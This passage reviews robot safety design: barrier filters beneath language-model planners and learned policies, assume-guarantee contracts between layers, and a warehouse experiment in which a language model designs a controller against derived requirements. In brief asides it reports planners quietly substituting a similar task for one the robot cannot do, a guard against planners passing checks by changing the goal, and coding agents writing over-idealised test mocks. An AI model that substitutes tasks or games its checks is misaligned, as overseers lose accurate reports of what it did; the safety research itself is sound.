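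Sometimes no command meets every condition. If two residents approach from opposite ends of the corridor and each is 0.9 metres away, the robot would have to back away from both at 0.1 metres per second, using the numbers from the first example, and it can't move in both directions at once.

If the robot is slow, a single approaching resident can make the barrier condition impossible to meet. In the dim corridor, the operational layer capped the speed at 0.35, but at d_min the barrier requires the robot to retreat at 0.5. Ames and colleagues' definition requires every state to have a permitted command that meets the condition, so h is not a control barrier function under this cap. The distance barrier therefore works only if the robot can retreat as fast as people can approach and has room behind it. A slow robot in a narrow corridor may have neither the speed nor the room. For such a robot,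 guaranteeing that it will have stopped before anyone touches it is more realistic than guaranteeing no collision.

Designers handle programs that have no solution in different ways. Bensalem and colleagues switch to a fallback such as a safe stop. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a filter that may break the barrier condition, with a penalty to discourage large breaches. The shield for robot arms in Agarwal's *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) sends the original command to the motors and logs the event. Sending the original command seems the worst choice, because it removes the protection just when the robot has run out of safe options. A stop is usually better, provided the designer has certified it too.

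A filter learned in advance can fail in the same situation. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), the learned controller sometimes steered an arm away from one obstacle and into another nearby.

### Filters beneath a language model

*Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) presents SAFER, a system that combines barriers with a language-model planner. One model writes the plan, and a second reviews it for hazards and lists limits for each robot. A parser turns these limits into barriers. "Must not collide with table A" becomes a fixed shape around the table, and "stay away from users" becomes a region that moves with each person. If the reviewing model omits a limit, the filter has no barrier for it.

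Khan and colleagues tested SAFER's planning on 40 benchmark tasks for one to three robots. Compared with GPT-4o alone, SAFER cut safety violations by 47% when it ran on GPT-4o and by 77.5% when it ran on DeepSeek-r1. The second figure includes the effect of switching to a stronger model. Neither figure measures how well the barriers work, because another language model counted the violations by reading the plans. The evidence for the barriers is one demonstration with two real robot arms, in which an arm drew back as a person approached. The system located the person with motion-capture cameras and a tracking helmet, which residents of a care home are unlikely to wear.

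Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE-LLM*, did measure the effect of a barrier check, though only in simulation. Their system uses a language model to plan the flight of a drone that chases another drone among obstacles. The model chooses a rough direction, and the check finds the smallest clearance anywhere in a cone around it. The cone might be 10 degrees for precise tracking and 60 degrees for an emergency. In the main test, the drone caught its target in 90% of episodes and stayed out of danger throughout in 92%. Zhao and colleagues then placed the obstacles at random and removed parts of the system, including a module that retrieves expert knowledge for the model:

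| Barrier check | Knowledge retrieval | Target caught | Episodes without danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 80% | 85% |
| Yes | No | 55% | 90% |
| No | Yes | 70% | 45% |
| No | No | 50% | 60% |

The check made the drone much safer without making it less successful. Retrieval helped the drone catch its target but also made it take more risks. Every figure is a multiple of 5%, which suggests only about 20 episodes per row, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

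Zhao and colleagues describe the safety as provable, but the drone still got into danger in 10% to 15% of the episodes with the check. One likely reason is that a language model, rather than a quadratic program, steers the drone away when the check finds a hazard. The proof also has a weakness because it blends the barriers for several directions into a weighted average, which can be positive while one of the barriers is negative. With other language models, the share of danger-free episodes fell as low as 65%, so the drone's safety still depended on the model.

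### Filters on learned policies

A barrier filter needs only commands, so it can also protect a robot whose vision-language-action model never writes a plan. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, did this for an arm running π0.5, one such model. They build the barrier from a live map by solving Poisson's equation with the value set to zero on every obstacle. The solution is positive in free space, so it can serve as h for each of many points on the arm.

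With the filter, the arm avoided collisions in 91.2% of episodes on a simulated benchmark, up from 23.1% without it, and task success rose from 49.1% to 55.5%. When the researchers left the object in the gripper out of the calculation, avoidance fell to 76.7%. Wilkinson and colleagues delete the object the arm is supposed to grasp from the map, because the filter would otherwise keep the arm away from it. If the system deletes the wrong object, the filter no longer keeps the arm away from that object.

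Agarwal's shield uses the same model to cover an arm's gripper, wrist and forearm, and follows one moving hazard. In simulation, the share of episodes in which the hazard was disturbed fell from 65.6% to 27.3%. On a real arm, the shield reduced contact with the hazard from 11 of 16 runs to 3 of 16.

Agarwal also tested how many of the remaining failures come from poor perception. In one simulated condition, the failure rate was 46.0% without the shield and 22.4% with it. Giving the shield the hazard's exact shape and position lowered the rate only to 18.4%. Most of the remaining failures must have other causes, which may include the unprotected elbow and upper arm and the approximate model of how the arm's links move.

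### Timing

A filter has to run much faster than the model that it supervises. These are the rates in the two systems:

| Part | Wilkinson and colleagues | Agarwal |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 10 times a second | One 177-millisecond call per ten actions |
| Obstacle positions | 40 times a second | 4 times a second |
| Filter | 150 times a second | 20 times a second |

Solving the quadratic program takes Agarwal's system only about 2 milliseconds. Stale information is a bigger problem, because a person walking at 1 metre per second moves 2.5 centimetres between updates in the first system and 25 centimetres in the second. Agarwal's simulated hazards moved at only 5 centimetres per second.

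Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, measured the delay in a camera system that stops an industrial robot when someone comes too close. They use a language model only at design time, to turn the machinery standard ISO 13849 into a formula for engineers to check:

d ≥ v_rel × T_stop + 1.5 × d_brake

Here v_rel is the highest speed at which the person and robot approach each other, T_stop is the delay from camera to decision, and d_brake is the robot's braking distance. Two small computer boards run the check separately and monitor each other for faults. The delay averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds, and the longest in 10,000 cycles was 57.66 milliseconds. That many cycles take only about six minutes, so a longer delay could still occur. Huang and colleagues don't claim the system is certified.

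The formula also underestimates the distance needed, because the person keeps walking while the robot brakes. If a care robot with the same brake as before and a resident approach each other at 0.5 metres per second each, the formula gives a distance of 0.37 metres. But the robot needs 0.83 seconds to brake, and the two cover 0.68 metres before it stops. The shortfall would be smaller for an industrial robot that brakes quickly.

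The boards detected a stalled AI processor in 2 milliseconds. They took 2 seconds to detect a sensor fault because the designers chose a long threshold to avoid false alarms. The other board should keep monitoring during those 2 seconds. But if the fault affects both boards, the robot and the resident could move 2 metres closer together before the system reacts.

### What the layer depends on

The published A_F leaves out most of what the functional layer needs. A fuller version would include at least these assumptions:

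- The model of the robot's motion is accurate, even when the robot carries a load.
- The delay from sensor to motor has a known upper limit.
- Nobody approaches faster than v_h.
- The motors and brakes carry out the filter's commands.
- The sensors detect everyone nearby.

Tests of filters often make these assumptions true by design. In *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), for example, the researchers made the obstacles slower than the robot arm. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a fast obstacle could require the arm to exceed its own speed limits. *Can I join you?* (2026), which tests a filter on robots that move as a group, calls it a safety intervention rather than a guarantee, because the one robot under human control may move in ways that the model doesn't allow for. Filters can also depend on assumptions about sensing. According to *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical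 switching* (2026), one recent filter for humanoid robots assumes that the shape of the surroundings is already known.

The operational layer can't guarantee everything the functional layer assumes. It can check that the floor is dry and the corridor is bright, but these checks don't show that the brakes work or that nobody will run. G_O therefore implies A_F only while A_F leaves out these last two conditions. A brake test before each trip would cover the first, but the limit on human speed will remain an estimate.

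Even if every assumption is true, the layer checks only motion and force. The robot can deliver the wrong medicine to Room 12 with the same path, speed and grip as the right one, and the filter will not stop it. A low-level check can cover some dangers of this kind if it has the right rules. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) translates written laboratory rules into checks that run alongside a barrier-style filter. In simulation, better translation of the rules cut the rate of unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%. One check blocks the robot from mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach, but it works only if the system knows what each container holds. A similar check for medicines would need each resident's prescription, which the system cannot get by measuring the robot's motion.

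## What passes down and up between the layers

Each upper layer passes down a plan, a set of caps and a set of zones. Bensalem and colleagues write the user layer's output as p_U, caps_U and zones_U. The operational layer combines these with sensor data and the ODD's limits to produce p_O, caps_O and zones_O. The plan p_O is either p_U or, after a rejection, the shortened plan. The functional layer carries out p_O under the merged limits of all three layers.

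Removing part of a plan can stop the rest from working. Suppose the robot plans to fill a jug at the tap in Room 15 and take it to Room 18. If the operational layer removes Room 15, the robot arrives in Room 18 with an empty jug, and the plan no longer does what G_U guarantees. The user layer should therefore recheck a shortened plan if any remaining step depends on a deleted one.

### Merging the limits

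The published rule for merging takes the smallest of the caps and the union of the zones:

caps_final = min(caps_U, caps_O, caps_F)

zones_final = zones_U ∪ zones_O ∪ zones_F

Suppose the robot wants to hand a glass of water to the resident of Room 12, who is in bed with the curtains drawn. The layers might set these limits (the figures are illustrative):

| Limit in Room 12 | User layer | Operational layer | Functional layer | Merged |
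|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, at most | 0.5 m/s | 0.35 m/s | 0.6 m/s | 0.35 m/s |
| Contact force, at most | 20 N | none | 15 N | 15 N |
| Distance from base to resident, at least | 0.5 m | 0.8 m | 0.3 m | 0.8 m |
| Closed areas | bathroom | wet floor by the window | gap behind the bed | all three |

The distance row departs from the published rule of taking the smallest value. Bensalem and colleagues include proximity among the caps, but a larger minimum distance is stricter, so the smallest value, 0.3 metres, would be the laxest of the three. For any "at least" limit, the designer has to take the largest value instead. Each cap also has to specify where it applies, or the limit for this dark room would slow the robot down in bright corridors too.

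With that correction, merging can only tighten the limits. The merged limits permit only actions that all three layers permit, which may leave no way of doing the task. If the robot's arm reaches 0.6 metres from its base and the resident can't reach out, the robot can't hand over the glass from 0.8 metres away. No layer's limit is wrong, since poor light justified the operational layer's larger minimum distance. Somebody could switch on a lamp, or the robot could leave the glass on a table, but either would be a different plan.

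Zones can have the same effect. The user layer closes bedrooms from 13:00 to 14:30, and the operational layer might close Room 18 from 14:30 to 15:00 while the floor dries. In that case, a robot that hasn't visited Room 18 by 13:00 can't do so before the caregiver's deadline.

Because no layer may relax another's limit, a designer has to write any exception into the limit itself, for example "0.8 metres, or 0.3 metres during a handover at less than 0.1 metres per second".

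When a task becomes impossible, the caregiver needs to know which limits conflict. The system in *LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) can sometimes work this out. A language model uses Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs, to write down the conditions that every valid action must meet. A separate program then looks for an action that meets them all. If one condition fails for every possible action, the program proves that the task is impossible and reports that condition. But it couldn't prove this for the handover, because the robot can meet the distance limit or reach the resident, just not both at once. The program's search would find nothing, and Fan and colleagues point out that a failed search doesn't prove that no valid action exists.

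### Checking the links

The contract chain holds if each layer's guarantee implies the next layer's assumption. For the care-home robot, the published contracts line up like this:

| Layer | What it assumes | What the layer above guarantees | Does the link hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | An authorised person made the request | There is no layer above | No |
| Operational | The plan goes only to permitted places, handles its "ifs" and breaks no rule | The same | Yes, by definition |
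| Functional | The true surroundings are within the ODD, and speed is at most v_max | The robot stays within the ODD and its current limits | Only if the estimate is right |

Bensalem and colleagues define A_O as G_U, so the middle link holds by definition and is less informative than it looks. The operational layer depends on an accurate light sensor and an up-to-date room schedule, but A_O includes neither requirement.

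The last link has a problem under either reading of G_O. If G_O is about the true surroundings, it implies A_F, but the operational layer can't verify that it has met G_O, because it has only an estimate. If G_O is about the estimate, the layer can meet it every time, but G_O no longer implies A_F, as the earlier 60-lux reading in a 40-lux corridor shows.

A limit on the sensor's error repairs the link. If the reading is never more than 15 lux too high and the layer requires a reading of at least 65 lux, the corridor must meet the ODD's minimum of 50 lux. But with the averaged readings from the earlier lighting example, the reading would still be more than 15 lux too high about once in 740 times, so the link would hold nearly always. The layer would also refuse 16% of trips through a corridor with an acceptable 70 lux.

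Cameras and learned perception need a more elaborate version. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses perception contracts, which state, for each true state, the set of outputs that the perception software may produce in a given range of environments. An engineer can work backwards from an output to the states that could have caused it. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) explains why control barrier functions need something similar. Their mathematics uses the true state, so a command based on the estimated state can break the safety limit unless it allows for the estimation error. Robust control barrier functions allow for this error if it has a fixed bound.

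Someone still has to establish the bound. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) assumes that the robot's map of safe space already allows for sensor errors, and leaves certifying the perception software to others. That is reasonable for a paper about control, but a care home needs both the controller and certified perception software.

### Leftover assumptions and their owners

No upper layer guarantees the functional layer's other assumptions, such as the limits on walking speed and sensor delay. Under the composition formula, they remain assumptions of the combined contract, so the care home and its suppliers have to ensure that they hold. The care home and suppliers may not know that the robot's safety depends on their doing so.

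To find these leftovers, a designer can write down every fact that a layer's safety argument uses and cross out those that another layer guarantees. Each remaining fact should go to a named person or company. Part of the list might be:

| Leftover assumption | Layer that needs it | Owner | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person logged in is who the system thinks | User | The home's manager | Personal badges, automatic logout |
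| The light reading is at most 15 lux too high | Operational | The sensor's supplier | Calibration twice a year |
| The room schedule is up to date | Operational | The nurse on duty | A check at each shift change |
| Nobody approaches faster than 1.5 m/s | Functional | The robot's designer | Measured walking speeds, a review after each near miss |
| The delay from sensor to motor is at most 60 ms | Functional | The software integrator | A timing test after each update |
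| The motion model is accurate under load | Functional | The robot's maker | Braking tests with full trays |

The first row gives the assumption that remains about the authorised request if the user layer checks permissions itself. If a caregiver lends a visitor a badge, the visitor can get past both the login system and the user layer. Adding another check would add another assumption, so at some point a person has to take responsibility.

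Fan and colleagues give a list of this kind for LEAP. They say its certificates don't cover four things: whether the robot's estimates include the true scene, whether the arm follows its commands, whether the conditions hold between the points checked, and whether contact follows the physical laws in the model. Each plan carries a record of the claims behind it, so an engineer can trace a failure either to the conditions or to the world. The items on the list have no owners, but a company using the system could assign them.

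### Signals and new plans

Information also has to travel upward, because the lower layers detect things that the upper ones can't. In Room 18, for example, the functional layer detects the moved furniture and sends the operational layer a safety signal and an updated obstacle map. The operational layer then revises its limits and sends a signal to the user layer, which can notify the caregiver or request a new plan.

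In Bensalem and colleagues' design, the functional layer reports "nominal", "override" or "MRC" (for minimal risk condition). The operational layer then reports its own state, and the user layer gives its verdict last. The obstacle map is more useful than any of these words, because "override" alone wouldn't help the planner decide whether to try another route, try another table or wait for someone to move a chair.

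Bensalem and colleagues say the user layer recomputes the plan. It would be safer for the language-model planner to write the new plan and for the user layer only to check it, since otherwise the same component would write and approve the plan. The loop also makes the information sets even less distinct, because a new plan for Room 18 depends on furniture the robot has seen.

Not every certificate needs renewing when the plan changes. A sensible rule is to renew a certificate if anything it was based on has changed. Suppose the robot can either reach the original table by another route or leave the glass on a dresser:

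| Certificate | Same table, new route | Dresser instead |
|---|---|---|
| The caregiver may give this order | Keep | Keep |
| The plan does what the caregiver asked | Keep | Renew, since the resident may not reach the dresser |
| The plan respects rest hours and the deadline | Renew if the timing changes | Renew if the timing changes |
| The surroundings are within the ODD | Renew | Renew |
| The precomputed safe envelope is valid | Renew | Renew |
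| The distance barrier is valid | Keep, since it uses live measurements | Keep |

To apply the rule, the robot has to store each certificate with its inputs, such as the time and the version of the map.

The planner must also not pass the check by quietly changing the task. LEAP has a good safeguard against this. After a failed attempt, the language model may revise its estimates and most of its conditions, but not the ones that state the goal, and the new plan must pass the checks before it runs. LEAP was tested on 200 simulated tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that alters familiar scenes so that memorised movements fail. Allowing one new plan corrected 67 of the 77 failures, which raised the success rate from 61.5% to 95.0%. These figures measure finished tasks, not safety. Under the same safeguard, the care robot could take a new route on its own but would have to ask the caregiver about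 the dresser.

New limits can also arrive while the robot is moving, which Bensalem and colleagues leave as an open problem. If the operational layer lowers v_max from 0.5 to 0.35 metres per second, braking as in the corridor example takes a quarter of a second and about 11 centimetres. Until then the robot exceeds v_max, so A_F is false and the functional layer's contract guarantees nothing. A new distance limit can be worse, because a robot 0.6 metres from a resident breaks a limit of 0.8 metres as soon as that limit arrives. Each new limit should therefore come with a deadline, and the old limits should apply until then.

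### Skills the planner can rely on

A planner makes assumptions too. A plan that includes "pick up the glass" assumes that the robot has that skill and that the skill works. These assumptions need guarantees from the layers below, which run in the opposite direction to the contract chain.

*Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026) describes an interface that gives the planner part of what it needs. The planner, a language model, writes behaviour trees, which are branching programs that set out which skills to run, in what order, and what to try if one fails. It first retrieves the robot's contract, which lists the skills with their parameters and conditions for success and failure, the permitted ways of combining them, and optional templates for common tasks, such as searching several places for an object. The robot checks each tree against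 the contract before running it and returns any errors to the model, which may try again up to five times.

The researchers tested two models on 110 simulated tasks, with and without the templates:

| Model | Templates | First tree valid | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 110 | 106 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 108 | 101 |
| Gemma4:31b | Yes | 99 | 91 |
| Gemma4:31b | No | 97 | 55 |

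The templates helped the smaller model, Gemma, a great deal. On the 12 tasks that involved searching for an object and putting it somewhere, it completed seven with the templates and none without them. The bottom row also shows that a valid tree doesn't guarantee success, since Gemma wrote one on the first attempt for 97 tasks but completed only 55. On 14 tasks with a real wheeled robot, both models did well and the templates gave no clear benefit. People judged success on these tasks by watching. The system didn't replan during a run.

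The models were worse at recognising what the robot couldn't do. Salfity and colleagues gave them ten requests that needed skills the robot lacked, and the models refused only five to seven, depending on the model and robot. In most of the other cases they wrote a valid tree for a similar task. When asked to call the elevator, for example, a model might have the robot drive to it and wait. The robot's check passes such a tree because every skill in it exists. The user layer has to catch the substitution by comparing the plan with the request.

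This contract is closer to a catalogue than to an assumption-guarantee pair (A, G), because it doesn't guarantee that a skill will work. A fuller entry for carrying a glass might assume a load under 0.5 kilograms and a dry floor, and guarantee that the glass arrives upright within 60 seconds in at least 97% of runs. The planner could then check whether its plan meets these assumptions.

The planner would also need to know when a skill had failed. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes learned skills that report the conditions they predict as they act, so that a planner can choose the next skill, check effects and replan. These reports are predictions rather than independent measurements, so a skill could report that the glass is on the table when it is on the floor. A camera or a weight sensor should confirm anything important.

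*Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs for Safe and Trustworthy Robotic Manipulation* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes stricter checks on skill calls for a robot arm that pours water, coffee beans and other materials. A call to the pouring skill specifies a target container, a tilt angle and a duration. The interface checks that the call has the right format, the numbers are within range and the container exists in the current scene. A motion planner then works out the movement and tests it for collisions in a 3D model of the scene before the arm moves. If this step fails, the language model receives a specific error, such as "TargetUnreachable", and can retry or ask the user.

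Each version of the system made ten attempts at each of four tasks:

| Version | Successes (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29 |
| Fixed script instead of a language model | 20 |
| No set order of actions | 19 |
| No return to a safe pose between stages | 16 |
| No retries | 10 |

The script succeeded nine times on the easiest task, against eight for the full system, but only once on the hardest, where the full system succeeded six times. Retries made the biggest difference because many failures were temporary, such as a grasp the arm couldn't reach from one angle but could from another. No version removed only the safety checks, so the experiment doesn't measure how much they contribute.

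In a separate test on a real robot, the system moved fruit into a bowl successfully in nine of ten attempts. The other attempt ended in a collision because the position estimated from the camera was wrong for an object near the edge of its view. The arm's path was clear of the objects' estimated positions but not their real ones. The system also had no feedback during the movement that might have corrected the mistake.

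### When two layers rely on each other

Once guarantees flow both ways, they can form a circle. Suppose the robot can estimate its position accurately only at 0.35 metres per second or less, because faster driving blurs the camera image. Suppose also that the functional layer keeps to that limit in the dim corridor only while the position estimate is accurate, because otherwise it may not detect that the robot is in the corridor. The operational layer's contract then assumes that the robot keeps to the speed limit and guarantees an accurate position estimate, and the functional layer's contract does the reverse.

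If the robot drives down the corridor at a speed of 0.5 with a wrong position estimate, both assumptions are false, so both layers satisfy their contracts vacuously. An engineer can't prove that the speed and position are right by using each to justify the other.

Ordering the guarantees in time removes the circular dependence between them. The robot starts at its dock, standing still in a known position, so both guarantees hold at the start without relying on each other. Suppose an accurate position up to now ensures a safe speed through the next control step, and a safe speed up to now ensures an accurate position through the next step. Then both guarantees hold at the first step, therefore at the second, and so on for the whole run.

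Saoud, Girard and Fribourg (2021), in *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems*, make this precise for systems that change continuously, where there is no "next step". A component satisfies its contract weakly if its guarantee holds for as long as its assumption has held. Weak satisfaction is enough when the links between components form no circle. For circles in general, they require strong satisfaction, which means that the guarantee on the component's output must hold at time zero without relying on the other components in the circle, and after that must always hold for longer than the assumption has held so far, by some δ > 0.

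If the extra time shrinks at each step, from half a second to a quarter to an eighth and so on, the argument never gets past one second. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud (2024), in *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties*, solve this by requiring the set of guaranteed outputs to include its boundary, for example "at most 0.35" rather than "less than 0.35". The guarantee then still holds at one second, and the argument can continue from there.

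Their paper also has an example of what goes wrong with weak satisfaction. A component starts at x = 0, and x changes at a rate equal to the cube root of its input. (It can also jump, which doesn't matter here.) Its contract assumes that the input stays at zero and guarantees that x does too, which is true. But if we connect the output x to the input, the equation becomes

rate of change of x = ∛x

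One solution is x = 0 forever, and another is x = (2t/3)^(3/2), which reaches 1 after 1.5 seconds. In the second solution, the assumption and the guarantee fail at the same time, so no component in a larger circle of dependencies would be the first to break its contract.

Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud extend the theory to systems that both change smoothly and jump, as a robot's behaviour does when a new plan or limit arrives. Strong satisfaction also requires the guarantee to still hold after the next jump. Their theorems together imply that in a simple loop of two components, only one needs to satisfy its contract strongly.

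A practical way to meet this requirement is to leave some slack. Suppose the functional layer keeps the speed at or below 0.30 whenever the position estimate is accurate, and the speed never jumps by more than 0.04 at once. The speed then stays within 0.35, the limit the operational layer assumes, for at least a moment after the position estimate goes wrong. The designer still has to show separately that the robot starts within its limits.

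This step-by-step argument works for guarantees that something bad never happens, because any breach occurs at a specific moment, but not for guarantees like "the robot will eventually deliver the water", which can go unfulfilled indefinitely without being broken at any particular moment. If a planner relies on a skill finishing, the skill's contract should therefore include a deadline.

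## Computing one part's contract from its neighbours': a warehouse-robot experiment

So far, somebody has written each contract by hand, and an engineer has then checked whether the contracts fit together. If the whole robot and all but one of its parts have contracts, an engineer can instead calculate what the remaining part must guarantee.

Damera and colleagues tried this in simulation on the warehouse robot that spoils its own perception by turning too fast. They calculated a contract for the robot's local controller, the program that sets its speed and turning rate, and gave it to a language model as a specification. The model designs the controller before the robot runs, and doesn't plan errands or receive requests like the caregiver's. The parts around the controller aren't the three layers, but each has an assumption and a guarantee, so the same calculation could produce a contract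 for a layer.

### The contract quotient

Let (A, G) be the contract of the whole robot and (A₁, G₁) the contract of the part it already has, both saturated. The contract quotient is the weakest requirement on the missing part that makes the whole robot meet its contract. Any other requirement that achieves this refines the quotient, so the quotient leaves the designer as much freedom as possible. Íncer Romeo, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues, in *Quotient for Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, published the general formula in 2018:

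A_new = A ∩ G₁

G_new = (G ∩ A₁) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G₁)

The new part may assume A because the whole robot may, and it may assume G₁ because the existing part provides it. It must deliver G, the robot's goal. It must also keep A₁ true, because the existing part is required to deliver G₁ only when A₁ holds. The last term, ¬(A ∩ G₁), only saturates the contract. If there are several existing parts, the engineer composes their contracts first.

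The term A₁ is the easiest to forget. Suppose the care-home robot must always stop within 0.3 metres. It already has the brake that assumes v ≤ 0.6, and the missing part is the planner. Then

A_new = {d ≤ 0.3 or v > 0.6}

G_new = {d ≤ 0.3 and v ≤ 0.6} ∪ {d > 0.3 and v ≤ 0.6} = {v ≤ 0.6}

The robot's goal specifies only a stopping distance, but the calculation gives the planner a speed limit. With the cheaper brake, that limit is v ≤ 0.4. Damera and colleagues call a condition like this a preservation obligation, a requirement that one component not violate its neighbours' assumptions about it.

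The calculation suits any company that buys some parts and commissions others. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) gives the example of a manufacturer that has a specification for a vehicle and already owns a powertrain. The quotient describes exactly the components that would complete the vehicle.

The quotient offers no protection if the existing part fails to meet its guarantee. Íncer Romeo and colleagues also derive a stricter contract that still applies then. In the brake example, it would require the planner to guarantee both v ≤ 0.6 and d ≤ 0.3, which amounts to adding a second brake. Damera and colleagues use the ordinary quotient but also wrap the controller in fixed code that brakes when sensor data are missing or too old.

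### The robot and its neighbours

The simulated robot has 90 seconds to drive 12 metres across a warehouse and stop at a dock. It must finish within 0.10 metres of the right position and about 9 degrees of the right heading, without exceeding 0.5 metres per second. A worker starts 1.5 metres to the side of the route and walks across it at 0.5 to 0.85 metres per second. The researchers time the walk so that a robot that never gives way would meet the worker. Until it docks, the robot must stay at least 0.40 metres from the worker's body.

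The controller issues a command 20 times a second. Its three neighbours are fixed, and their contracts include these terms (1 radian is about 57 degrees):

| Neighbour | What it assumes about the controller | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Turns at 0.8 rad/s or less while a person is in view | Reports are at most 0.40 s old and overstate the distance to a person by at most 0.30 m |
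| Localisation | Turns at 1.0 rad/s or less during the 2 s before each stop | Estimated position is within 0.05 m at rest and 0.50 m in motion |
| Drive | Turns at 1.0 rad/s or less | The robot moves at most 0.02 m further than its commanded speed implies |

The middle column contains the controller's three preservation obligations. None of them appears in the mission, which specifies only speed, clearance and docking.

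Some of these bounds come from measurement. For example, the contract for the whole system assumes that no part of the worker's body approaches faster than 1.5 metres per second, because the fastest limb in the recordings reached 1.385. After trial runs, the researchers changed four bounds and fixed a fault in how the perception software used the camera image. Any error in the contracts used to calculate a requirement carries over into the result, so these measurements and trials matter as much as the formula.

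### A rule the controller can follow

The quotient still refers to the true distance between the robot and the worker, which the controller can't observe, so it has to be turned into a rule about signals the controller receives.

*Pacti* (2023), a paper about software for such calculations, gives a small example of this problem. Two parts are connected in series. The first turns an input i of at most 1 into an output o of at most 2i. The second turns o into a final output, which must be at most 2i + 1. The second part doesn't receive i, but it can always meet this limit by adding at most 1 to o, because o is at most 2i. This rule also excludes some acceptable outputs. If i is 1 and o is 0, the final output could be as high as 3, but the rule limits it to 1.

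For the warehouse robot, Damera and colleagues add up everything that could make the true distance smaller than the reported one:

reported distance ≥ 0.74 + s + 1.5 × (age + gap)

The 0.74 metres consist of the required 0.40, the 0.30 by which perception may overstate the distance, and 0.02 each for the drive and the person's movement. The term s is how far the robot may have moved since the observation, including the time until the next command. The last term is how far the worker may have moved in the same time, where "age" is the age of the report and "gap" is the time until the next command. At full speed, with a report 0.40 seconds old and the next command 0.05 seconds away, the rule requires a reported distance of about 1.64 metres, compared with the 0.40 that someone who read only the mission might have required.

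Docking works the same way. The robot must stop within 0.10 metres of the right position, and localisation may be wrong by up to 0.05 metres, so the estimated position must be within 0.05 metres of the right one. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* makes a similar allowance for a car's emergency braking. With an obstacle 5 metres ahead, the safety rule permits a speed of at most 4 metres per second at the next step. The car may miss its commanded speed by up to 0.5 metres per second, so the controller can command at most 3.5.

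The rule for the warehouse robot is safe if the contracts are right, but it's stricter than the quotient because it assumes that all the errors occur at once, each in the worst direction. The language model received this derived requirement, which also includes the three turning limits.

A quotient can also be impossible for any real controller to meet, since the formula doesn't account for what a component can know in advance. Localisation's assumption covers the two seconds before each stop, but a controller can't always foresee that it will have to stop for someone. A controller that never turns faster than 0.8 radians per second meets all three turning limits without predicting anything. Damera and colleagues wrote one to show that a working design was possible. Their first version turned at 1.9 radians per second, a mistake they found when it failed the derived requirement.

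### Why tests with ideal neighbours miss the fault

For comparison, the researchers also wrote a mission-only requirement. It assumes that the three neighbours are ideal, with exact and immediate reports, and says the controller must keep a reported distance of 0.40 metres. Its test uses mocks, which are simple stand-ins that behave like these ideal neighbours.

Such a test won't reveal two ways a controller can be unsafe. The controller may leave no room for a report that is late or inaccurate but still within the neighbour's guarantee, or it may break a neighbour's assumption.

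Damera and colleagues prove that more testing of this kind doesn't help. Two controllers may behave identically when every report is exact, even though only one of them slows down when a report is old. The ideal mocks never send an old report, so both controllers produce the same runs and receive the same verdict, however many scenarios the engineer tries.

To account for late and inaccurate reports, the tester can make the mocks as bad as their contracts allow. In the test for the derived requirement, every observation is 0.40 seconds old and the worker appears 0.30 metres further away than they are. These mocks may not reveal that the controller has broken a neighbour's assumption, because a contract doesn't describe how a part behaves once its assumptions are broken. For example, a mock localiser that is always wrong by 0.05 metres will still be wrong by only 0.05 metres after the controller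 has turned the robot too fast. The test therefore has to check the turning rate itself. This is easy even with ideal mocks, because the turning rate is the controller's own output, but the tester has to know that there is a limit.

Mocks are common in software that AI agents write. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined more than 1.2 million changes to software projects from 2025. Among the changes that touched tests, 36% of those by coding agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Hora and Robbes counted mocks but didn't judge whether each one was too ideal, and they didn't select the projects for robotics. Still, an agent that writes both a controller and its mocks could easily leave the same tolerance out of both.

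### Which designs passed

The language model was a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8, which ran on the same workstation as the simulator and was well behind the leading models of late 2026. It worked under three conditions. In the first, it received the derived requirement, and in the second, the mission-only requirement. In the third, it received a plain-English task that listed the mission, the neighbours' bounds and the turning limits, and it had to work out the safety margins itself.

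In each experimental condition, the model had up to six attempts at writing a whole controller, then up to six at writing a governor, a smaller program that corrects the commands of the robot's existing route follower. After a failed test, it received the worst scenario for each requirement it had broken. None of its controllers or governors passed, so the researchers let it choose from a menu of 384 governors with different settings.

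Other researchers have had more success with generated controllers. In *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller*, Tripathi, Akbarian Bafghi and Raissi (2026) had agents revise navigation code in response to test results, and the revised code was much more reliable than code written in one go. Their tests focused on navigation success. The warehouse test was harder to pass because a design had to meet every condition in all 482 scenarios.

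Of the 384 candidate governors, 12 passed the test for the derived requirement. All 12 also met the robot's own contract when its neighbours performed as badly as their contracts allow. The mission-only test was passed by 112 governors, of which 88 were unsafe under those conditions. The other 24 were safe, so the derived requirement rejected at least 12 safe designs.

A random choice from the 112 options on the menu would be unsafe about 79% of the time, but the model did better than that. Its first mission-only choice was safe, and three of its next twenty were unsafe. These choices weren't independent, because each request included a record of earlier attempts. The model's choice under the plain-English task was also safe.

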